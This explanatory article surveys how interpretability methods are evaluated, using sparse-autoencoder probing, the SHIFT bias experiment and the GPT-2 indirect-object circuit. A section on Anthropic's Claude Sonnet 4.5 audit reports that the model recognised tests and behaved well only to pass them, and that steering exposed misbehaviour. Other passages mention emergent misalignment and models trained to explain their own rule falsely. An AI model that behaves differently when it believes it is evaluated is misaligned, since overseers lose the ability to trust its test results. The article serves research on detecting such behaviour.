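# Evaluating interpretability methods: case-focused and model-focused studies

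## Two kinds of interpretability study

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the procedure by which a neural network learns, but they do not write what it learns, and nobody can read the resulting numerical weights the way a programmer reads code. Researchers have therefore built many tools for looking inside such models. They test these tools in two quite different ways, by checking whether a tool helps with some practical job or by checking whether the claims it yields about the model are true.

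An interpretability method takes in a trained model, and usually some inputs to run through it, and gives back a statement about how the model produces its outputs. The statement may take the form of a heat map over a photograph, a score, a diagram of connected parts or a sentence of English. Most of these methods work on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. Many look there for features: properties of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the activations represent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey a large number of methods, including these five:

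- A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, that most influenced the output.
- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a chosen property from a model's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.
- A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one behaviour.
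- Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, to change what the model does.

These methods support claims of very different strength. A saliency map shows which pixels mattered, but not what the model did with them. If a probe reads a person's gender from the activations with high accuracy, the activations contain that information, but the rest of the network may never use it. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a list of activation values as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active, and rebuilds the original values from those features. Nobody has to name the candidate features in advance, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may play no causal part in the model's behaviour. A circuit may capture only some of the computation behind a behaviour. Steering changes behaviour, but this is much weaker evidence than a precise account of the mechanism,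 meaning the internal parts that cause the behaviour and the steps they carry out. To show that a model uses the information it contains, researchers need an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the model's internals made to see how it affects the output.

### One classifier, two questions

Suppose a classifier learned to guess people's professions from short biographies in which gender and profession were correlated. It may have learned to recognise descriptions of the work, or it may have learned to guess the profession from the person's gender. The example comes from an experiment that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks describes in *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*.

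A case-focused study tests whether an interpretability method improves the outcome on a given case or task. For example, researchers might use a method to find the parts of a profession classifier that seem to track gender, switch those parts off, and measure the classifier's accuracy on biographies where gender no longer predicts profession. They would compare the result with a baseline, which is another way of doing the same job without the method. Readers can understand this accuracy score without knowing what a feature or a circuit is.

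A model-focused study tests whether the method yields true claims about the mechanisms inside the model. The claim might be that certain activations represent gender and that the guessed profession depends on them. To test it, researchers could alter only those activations, leaving the biography unchanged, and check whether the guess changes as predicted while unrelated outputs stay the same. The study can succeed without improving the classifier, for example by showing that the classifier computes gender but does not use it.

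Case-focused and model-focused studies differ in what their results are about, not in sample size. A case can be a single decision, one fault to repair or a whole benchmark with thousands of items, and a model-focused study may involve months of work on one component.

The labels "case-focused" and "model-focused" are descriptive, since the literature has no fixed names for the distinction. The nearest pairs are downstream task and basic science, or application and understanding. Marks defines a downstream application as a task whose goal makes no reference to interpretability, such as "make the model more honest" but not "find a circuit for this behaviour". David Bau, cited in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), defends interpretability as curiosity-driven science because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. The paper itself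 distinguishes how well a piece of work explains models from what its explanations enable people to do.

None of these pairs exactly matches the distinction between case-focused and model-focused studies. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* separates contributions of methodology, which show how best to solve some type of problem, from contributions of understanding, which give insight into a phenomenon. But the team wants both kinds of project to succeed at an objective task, which for understanding can be as simple as making a falsifiable prediction that comes true. Marks recommends downstream applications mainly as evidence that an insight is real. On that view, a case-focused result supports a model-focused claim. How far it can do so is one of the main points researchers disagree about.

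### The missing answer key

Researchers can measure how good an image classifier is by comparing its guesses with the correct labels, but explanations rarely come with labels. In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of his textbook, Christoph Molnar writes that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and that researchers can get something resembling it only by simulating data. For most trained models, nobody knows the true mechanism, so researchers can't check a proposed mechanism against it.

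One common substitute is to check an explanation against the model's predictions. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes this as the typical approach in the literature and proposes using artificial ground truth instead. Agreement with predictions is useful, but it cannot establish which mechanism produced them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on brittle shortcuts. An explanation that fits every output of one model would then fit every output of the other, but it would be wrong about how at least one of them works.

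Another substitute is expert opinion. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs experiments to work out what each component of a given circuit does. They graded it by having a second AI model match its descriptions to those in six circuit analyses published by human researchers. The agent looked competitive, but some of its disagreements with the experts turned out to come from problems in the published analyses. One analysis had labelled a component of the small language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", which means that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. It is hard to say whether the label is false, true only of some inputs, or too coarse.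 Two valid explanations of the same component may also differ in wording or level of abstraction, so a published answer is a poor standard for grading even when it is correct.

Better experts would still face another obstacle. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. It has to choose a masculine or feminine form, and it chooses the masculine "el doctor". Researchers find a single neuron whose activity determines this choice. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the system infers gender from profession and is arguably biased. It may instead respond to men, in which case the system is simply expressing the gender of the person in the sentence. Both explanations fit the training data equally well, and researchers could distinguish them only by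 testing sentences that break the pattern.

Researchers have no agreed answer key for checking explanations, so they evaluate each family of methods differently. Barez and colleagues note that researchers score sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering directions by how far behaviour shifts, although people use all three to steer models. They also find that papers often report hand-picked examples, leave out simple baselines, and favour persuasive explanations over faithful ones, meaning those close to the computation the model performs.

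Case-focused studies are appealing partly because the task comes with known correct answers. The person in the biography was a nurse or a surgeon, whatever happened inside the classifier. Model-focused researchers have to establish ground truth in other ways. They can derive predictions from a claim and test them by intervention, or they can first build a known mechanism into a model, as *Pando* (2026) does with models that follow a known decision tree.

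### Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy

The best-known attempt to classify these evaluations predates most of the methods above. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation in the field largely came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation, ordered from the most specific, which requires the most resources, to the most general, which requires the least.

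In application-grounded evaluation, people perform the real task with the system. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose with it, and the experimenters measure whether the explanations lead to better detection of errors, new facts or less discrimination. A natural baseline is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Such experiments are slow, take up experts' time and are easy to design badly, and shortening the task only partly reduces the time and effort required. Their advantage is that they directly test whether the system does what it was built to do.

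In human-grounded evaluation, lay volunteers do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Volunteers cost less than radiologists and there are more of them. The simplest design shows people two explanations and asks which is better. A more demanding one is forward simulation: a volunteer sees an explanation and an input and has to predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation the volunteer also sees the output, and has to name what would need to change for the model to give a different one. Barez and colleagues turn forward simulation into a score:

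explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If volunteers correctly predict 70% of a model's outputs with the explanation and 65% without it, the explanation improved their accuracy by five percentage points, and reporting the 70% alone would be misleading.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. It measures a formal property as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. One such proxy is the depth of a decision tree, on the assumption that people follow shallow trees more easily than deep ones. This kind of evaluation takes little beyond computing time and needs no ethics approval, so it suits methods that are still immature. Its value depends on how well the proxy reflects the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, and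 they list the choice of good proxies among the open problems.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule for choosing among the three is that the evaluation should match the claimed contribution. Researchers who claim to help with a particular application should test their method in that application, or at least with people doing a similar task. Researchers who claim to have found a better way of optimising some class of models, given a definition of interpretability, can rely on functional measures. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare a mismatched evaluation to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy, since the accuracy figures may be fine but don't measure reliability.

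Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Case-focused and model-focused studies differ in what the result is about, so each of the taxonomy's categories can include both kinds, as the biography classifier shows.

| Evaluation | Case-focused version | Model-focused version |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Recruiters who use the classifier catch more of its mistakes when they see explanations | Auditors whose job is to establish whether the model uses gender reach the right verdict |
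| Human-grounded | Volunteers correct more wrong guesses in a simplified exercise | Volunteers predict the classifier's guesses, right or wrong, from an explanation |
| Functionally grounded | Accuracy rises on biographies where gender and profession are unrelated | Altering the supposed gender features shifts the guesses as predicted |

Application-grounded evaluation, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, corresponds most closely to case-focused studies, since both judge a method by the outcome of a real task. But many case-focused studies are not application-grounded, because they are benchmark runs with no human subjects. Model-focused studies fit the scheme less well. Volunteers who predict a model's outputs well have shown that they know its behaviour, but they may still misunderstand its internals. The functional measures Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind, such as sparsity, describe the form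 of an explanation and don't measure whether it is true.

The reason is that Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. They count scientific understanding among the reasons for wanting interpretability, but their taxonomy has no separate category for whether an explanation is correct. Later authors separate understandability from correctness. Orgad and colleagues treat understandability as independent of faithfulness, since an explanation can describe a model accurately and still be of no use to the person reading it. Barez and colleagues make human interpretability one of five dimensions, alongside attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity. The matching rule has remained more useful than the categories. *What's your Use Case?* applies much the same idea within model-focused work by breaking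 the broad aim of mechanistic interpretability into separate claims and assigning each its own evaluation method.

Readers can learn very little even from a well-matched study. How much they learn depends largely on whether its claims are falsifiable, whether it includes controls, and how general its findings are. Lee and colleagues define a claim as falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. A control is a comparison without the claimed mechanism, such as a classifier that never had the chance to learn about gender, and it shows whether the method would report the mechanism even when it is absent. A finding is general to the extent that it holds beyond the inputs, model and training run that produced it.

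## Case-focused studies: testing whether a method helps on a task

In a case-focused study, researchers give several methods the same task, score the results, and check whether the interpretability method did better than the alternatives. A score of 86% means little unless readers know what someone could achieve in a few hours with standard statistical software. Most of the work in a good study therefore goes into the alternatives, and most of the later arguments are about them.

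### Setting up a fair comparison

Researchers begin with a task whose goal does not involve interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests or removing a bias, so that other kinds of method can compete. In a 2025 study of this kind at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for a task that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and on which their method might plausibly have an edge. The last condition favours the method, so the result is more informative if the method still does worse than the alternatives.

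Researchers then fix the resources that every method may use, including labelled examples and access to the model's internals. Marks gives the example of a technique for making a model more honest that works on the model's activations and learns from a set of honesty-related examples. It can fairly be compared with telling the model to be honest, putting some of the examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning the model (continuing its training) on the same examples. If one of these alternatives used ten times as many examples, the comparison would mostly show the effect of the extra data.

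Next, researchers compare the method with the strongest baselines they can find. Unlike controls, these baselines are alternative ways to do the task, so they need as much care as the method, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ask for in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Equal effort is difficult for researchers who have already spent a year on the method.

Finally, they report the gain over the best baseline:

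gain = score of the method − score of the best baseline

Researchers should choose a method's settings and variant using validation data that is separate from the test data. If they try fifty variants on the test data and report the best one, some of its lead will be due to luck.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a messaging company wants to flag scams. The researchers have 1,000 labelled messages and access to the activations of an open language model. They will test every method on 2,000 new messages, half of them scams of a type missing from the training data. For the interpretability method, a researcher reads descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's features, picks a dozen that seem to concern urgency, money and impersonation, and trains a small classifier on them.

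| Method | Accuracy | Lead of the interpretability method |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not a scam" | 50% | +36 points |
| A list of suspicious words | 71% | +15 points |
| Asking the model whether the message is a scam | 79% | +7 points |
| Interpretability method | 86% | |
| Logistic regression on all the activations | 89% | −3 points |

If the researchers had tested only the first three baselines, they could have truthfully reported a seven-point lead. But the method does worse than logistic regression, which learns a weight for each activation, adds up the weighted activations, and takes seconds to train on the same 1,000 messages. Chance would rarely produce a three-point gap with 2,000 test messages, though it easily could with 100.

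Suppose someone else fine-tunes a model on 50,000 extra labelled messages and reaches 96%. That result doesn't count in this comparison because the other methods didn't have those messages, though it may well be the only result the company cares about.

The interpretability method still works, and the dozen features evidently carry information about scams. But the study gives no evidence that finding them let the company do anything it couldn't already do more easily.

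### Why Marks wants researchers to compete

Two worries motivate Marks's view that such contests can validate an insight. The first is that a finding may be illusory, because a method can produce convincing results that reflect nothing real. Researchers have tests for such illusions, but they tend to invent a test only after a new type of claim has appeared.

Marks also worries that a finding may be true but unimportant. He imagines someone discovering that, because of a numerical quirk, the language model GPT-2 represents the phrase "tough luck" with a vector 1.00001 times as long as it should be, which nobody could put to use. He also compares interpretability to neuroscience, where some researchers have long hoped to develop a truth serum. They have probably made real discoveries that bear on the problem, but as far as Marks knows, no serum based on neuroscience works better than alcohol.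 Until researchers compare their methods with existing alternatives in this way, they can't easily tell whether they are a few insights away from a useful product or hundreds.

Solving a problem that nobody else can solve helps with both worries. An illusory insight should fail when people rely on it, and an insight that solves a problem is at least useful for something. Marks accepts toy problems, since the purpose is to validate the insight.

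His argument depends heavily on the words "nobody else". If a simple method does equally well, the interpretability method may have worked for the same simple reason, and its success would be poor evidence for its inventors' beliefs about the model's internals. Smith and colleagues likewise warn that researchers can succeed at a task for reasons quite different from the ones they had in mind.

Marks distinguishes three grades of test:

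- In a fair fight, the method has to beat every baseline that uses the same data and access.
- In a no-holds-barred test, rivals may also change the terms, for example by collecting or generating new data. The 50,000 extra scam messages would be allowed here.
- In the wild, the problem is one that arises in practice, as opposed to one that researchers set up for a demonstration.

Marks asks only for fair fights, which he thinks provide most of the validation. The other grades raise the question of whether anyone will face the problem. He thinks researchers can partly answer it by reasoning about which problems future AI systems will cause.

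### The biography experiment

Marks gives a biography classifier as an example of a fair comparison between methods. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses' using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test data contained all four combinations of profession and gender in equal numbers. Most standard remedies for this kind of bias need labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors, which the rules excluded from training.

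In their method, SHIFT, a program estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature affects the classifier's accuracy on the training data and selects the most influential ones, 67 in this study. A person then inspects each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the words whose probabilities change most when it is removed. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original, biased data.

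| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how accurately the classifier's outputs predict gender, so 50% is ideal. The original classifier mostly detected gender, and in its worst group it got fewer than a quarter of the professions right. SHIFT with retraining matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. That classifier is an upper bound rather than a fair comparison, because it used the forbidden examples.

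SHIFT comfortably outperformed the baseline, a concept bottleneck classifier whose only inputs are how closely the model's representation of a biography matches each of a list of concepts. Marks and colleagues also wanted to try SHIFT on individual neurons, but they could interpret almost none of them. When they instead used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy reached only 75.5%, so the autoencoder's features were clearly better units to work with.

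Marks later wrote that the concept bottleneck was the only reasonable baseline he and his co-authors could think of. Tim Hua tried another in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*. Hua removed pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training biographies and trained a classifier on what was left. It reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in its worst group, almost exactly the same as SHIFT with retraining.

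Hua got this result with activations from layer 1 of the model, whereas Marks and colleagues had used layer 4, where word deletion reached only 86.5%. Someone without balanced data would have had little basis for choosing layer 1, so the tie is somewhat less clear than it first appears. Still, word deletion takes almost no effort, while SHIFT requires trained sparse autoencoders and a person to read through dozens of features.

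Another of Hua's experiments helps explain why such a crude method does so well. Ten of the 55 features came from the start of the model, where it has looked up each word but not yet combined it with its neighbours. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for switching off only the other 45. SHIFT was removing a lot of information about individual words, which anyone could have removed by editing the text.

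Marks accepted the criticism in his reply to Hua, but pointed out that SHIFT had worked as intended. Switching off the features removed enough information about gender that the retrained classifier did not simply relearn it. But SHIFT didn't outperform the alternatives, and Marks now worries that it may just be an elaborate form of word deletion, in which case it would probably fail wherever word deletion fails. He considers the existing evidence that it would work more generally very weak.

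SHIFT has one advantage over word deletion, because it can expose a bias that nobody suspected. People have to suspect a gender bias before they can delete gendered words. The biography experiment couldn't measure this advantage, since the researchers had introduced the bias themselves. SHIFT would also lose on this task if any method were allowed, as Marks acknowledges, because a competitor could generate biographies of male nurses and female professors.

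### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

SHIFT outperformed neurons because it used sparse autoencoders, which by 2024 had become one of the most popular techniques in the field. In 2025, instead of relying only on the usual reconstruction scores, two teams tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, training classifiers on a model's activations. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan belonged to both teams, so the results are not fully independent.

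Both teams had reason to expect sparse autoencoders to do well. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, so it has many ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer, so it should perform better when examples are scarce or when the test data differ from the training data.

Linear probes served as the baseline, although they also work on activations and often count as an interpretability method. Marks does not count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier, because that doesn't require understanding anything about the model.

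Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They also made harmless prompts look dangerous, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a harmful request. The training set had 4,046 prompts. The most important test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training set.

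Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, which left almost no room for another method to do better. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the single-feature probes and the linear probe.

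Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. Smith and colleagues found that even a linear probe trained on an autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations.

One task with a nearly perfect baseline is a narrow test. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets, covering everything from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence logically follows from another. They also had a good way of measuring the gain, which they call the "quiver of arrows". Imagine a practitioner who has five standard kinds of probe and picks whichever does best on validation data. Now add sparse autoencoder probes to the collection and let the practitioner choose again:

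gain = test AUC of the choice with autoencoder probes available − test AUC of the choice without them

The gain can be negative, because a probe that scores best on the validation data may do worse on the test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the conditions harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples or making one class as rare as 5%. Neither change produced an average gain. In two other conditions, the validation data would have misled the practitioner, so the researchers compared autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probes did no better when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

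In one failure of the latter sort, a feature that responded to mentions of living rooms detected the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature's label was reasonable, but the feature was narrower than the concept the label suggested.

The study also shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. A team at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage on one dataset for autoencoder probes that used every word of a text, not just the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a better baseline, a probe that learns which words to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%.

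Kantamneni and Engels wanted sparse autoencoders to win, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe how promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. At one point, the autoencoder probes seemed to be winning on very noisy datasets. But the lead came from using the test data to pick the best result, and it vanished when they used validation data instead.

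It is less clear how much these results count against sparse autoencoders. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post argued that even an ideal autoencoder, one that found every feature the model uses, might do worse than the baselines. The model may have no single feature for "this headline made the front page", and a probe limited to a few features would then struggle, while logistic regression could combine hundreds of weak signals. The study also used the same layer for every task, which may have hurt autoencoder probes more than the baselines. Someone who replied agreed about the layers but doubted that it made much difference.

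Smith and colleagues came to have similar doubts about their own prediction. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be one that their autoencoders failed to learn. Accidental patterns may also have features of their own, in which case a probe with only a few features could rely on them as easily as any other probe. The results don't show which explanation is right. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because of the general pattern of results across studies. Other groups had reported disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and on steering, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deception. Smith and colleagues thought the few clear successes mostly came from niche or contrived settings.

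Both teams did find sparse autoencoders useful for debugging data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they found that only the harmless prompts included questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. The corrections probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

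Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found an autoencoder feature that identified ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, including many that the dataset labelled as correct. They later found that logistic regression could also identify such mistakes, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on sentences whose official labels appeared to be wrong. Kantamneni and Engels also found the autoencoder easier to use for this kind of work because tools for inspecting its features already existed.

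In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda writes that in his team's experience, sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Most case-focused studies test methods on known concepts, because it is much easier to score a method on finding something known than on finding something unexpected.

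### Steering and the choice of task

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares ways of steering language models, or changing their behaviour. According to Orgad and colleagues, it similarly showed that prompting and fine-tuning often outperform interpretability methods. For example, people who want a model to write more formally can usually just ask it to.

Marks argues in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* that researchers should expect this, because ordinary machine learning is very good at turning examples and feedback into behaviour. If people can easily produce a behaviour and recognise it when it occurs, they can train the model to show more or less of it, and interpretability is unlikely to do better. Marks lists steering with example data, building accurate classifiers and making models resist jailbreaks as typical cases. On this view, AxBench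 and the probing studies tested interpretability methods on tasks where competing methods were strongest.

Marks thinks interpretability has a better chance when something prevents the ordinary approach from working. Suppose all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier may learn to recognise the hospital, and collecting better data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. Or suppose a model cheats on programming tasks in ways too subtle for reviewers to notice, and asking the model doesn't reveal it. Feedback on its behaviour doesn't help because reviewers can't tell which behaviour is bad.

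He describes one success of this kind. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Marks and his colleagues trained models on insecure code with an interpretability-based technique for controlling what they learned. The models still learned to write insecure code but were up to ten times less misaligned than models trained in the usual way. The rules prohibited changing the training data, which people could often do in practice, so the result is a fair fight at best.

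Choosing tasks this way risks circularity. Researchers who keep adding restrictions until the baselines fail will eventually find a task where their method does better, and Marks admits that it's odd to start with a set of tools and look for problems that suit them. He also advises people outside research to try getting better data first. Success under restrictions is therefore relevant only to the extent that the restrictions are realistic.

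Two works from 2026 set stricter tests. In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to beat prompting and fine-tuning, to repeat the result across settings and random seeds, and to show that the change did not damage the model's other capabilities. *Pando* addresses a different problem. Many of the models that researchers use as test cases reveal their hidden information when questioned, which leaves an interpretability method with nothing to add. *Pando* therefore includes models that learned a decision rule from yes-or-no answers alone, and models that learned to give a false explanation of the rule, so that questioning them is unlikely to be enough.

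The negative results also concern particular methods. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model, have a better record on some practical tasks. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Agia and colleagues, who used influence functions to identify harmful examples in a robot's training data and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. This success is easy to explain in Marks's terms, because people can't readily tell from a robot's behaviour which training examples were harmful.

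### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known case of interpretability helping with a practical problem comes from Anthropic's 2025 pre-release audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The 0% was therefore poor evidence of how the model would behave when it believed the situation was real.

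Anthropic's interpretability researchers responded with steering. They recorded the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, which Nanda likens to "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". The difference between the activations gave them a direction associated with being tested. They subtracted that direction while the model retook the tests, and Google DeepMind puts the resulting rate of misaligned behaviour at roughly 8%.

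In Marks's terms, this was a test in the wild, because Anthropic had an audit to finish, its usual tool had stopped working, and nobody had designed the problem to suit steering. The result also gave the auditors specific examples of bad behaviour to examine, when previously they could not tell whether the model was well behaved or merely good at recognising tests.

The comparison with other methods is less complete. Sparse autoencoders did not beat the simple steering vector, despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind argues that more conventional methods, such as fine-tuning and better data, are often enough for other problems, but that it is very hard to build test scenarios realistic enough to fool a model of this kind. This is a good reason to expect steering to work better, but it is weaker evidence than a measured gain over well-made realistic scenarios, which might also have raised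 the rate above 0%.

The 8% figure also comes from one particular intervention on one set of tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. Subtracting a direction changes everything that depends on it, so the model might misbehave because the intervention impaired its judgement. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty of such work is verifying that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test, and that the new behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention. The steering also only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

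The researchers also did not need to know much about the mechanism. Google DeepMind says that they had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and counts this in favour of the approach because it worked anyway. The experiment shows only that one direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations has something to do with how it recognises a test. The same method might fail on the next model, which could represent tests differently or rely on several directions at once, and Anthropic would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

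## Model-focused studies: testing a claim about a mechanism

Anthropic's researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested without knowing how the model recognised a test. In a model-focused study, researchers try to explain that kind of mechanism and test the explanation by intervention.

The best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examines how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

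A study like this has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a behaviour and measure it. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and compared the two names' logits, the scores that the model computes for each possible next word before it converts them into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time, and its average lead was 3.56. A lead of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other one.
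2. They state a mechanism. In this case, some components detect that "John" appears twice, others pass that information on, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The claim has to say which components do what.
3. They intervene on those components.
4. They compare the new output with the prediction. If certain components copy the name, disabling them should shrink the lead, and disabling unrelated components should not.

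The steps overlapped in practice, because Wang and colleagues used interventions to find the mechanism as well as to test it.

### Ablation and activation patching

An ablation removes a component's contribution to show what the model does without it. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may depend on the component's usual output, so the model may fail for reasons that have little to do with the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, so they switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. These had the same grammar as the task sentences but used three different, unrelated names. The averages still carried the information that a name should come next, but not which name was repeated.

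Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose researchers run GPT-2 Small on the sentence about Mary and John, and then on a version in which Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi is the giver. They then rerun the original sentence, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the altered sentence. If the model now favors "Mary" over "John" by much less, the component carries information that differs between the two sentences. Researchers can also patch from the original sentence into the altered one to see whether a component is enough to restore the answer.

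A component can affect the output directly, or indirectly by changing what a later component does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these effects. It copies the activation only along chosen routes through the model, and everything else runs as usual.

### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues focused on GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. They worked backwards from the output, starting by patching each head's direct route to it. For three heads, this removed much of the correct name's lead.

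The researchers hypothesized that these three heads, which they called "name mover heads", attend to the correct name and copy it, and they tested both parts. On average, the heads directed 59% of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers simulated a head attending fully to some name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

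Another round of path patching identified four heads that direct the name movers to Mary rather than John by turning their attention away from the repeated name. A further round identified heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, one of which works against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this group protects the model from large penalties in training when its prediction is wrong.

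They also removed all three name movers at once, and the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads, most of which had contributed little before, took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. If removing the name movers had been their only test, they would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

Wang and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism on sentences outside the 15 templates. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a short sentence about Mary having a good day, the model scored "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the addition. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing about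 the circuit. Some of the heads also responded to the second "Mary" in a way that their analysis doesn't cover.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A plausible explanation involving 26 heads could still be wrong or incomplete, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. F(M) is the average lead of the correct name in the full model, and F(C) is the average lead when they ablate every attention head outside the circuit.

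A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The full model's lead was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit's lead was 3.10, or 87% of the original.

Faithfulness alone can mislead. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness but will have missed half of the mechanism. Completeness is a test for such omissions. For any set of components K taken from the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model equally:

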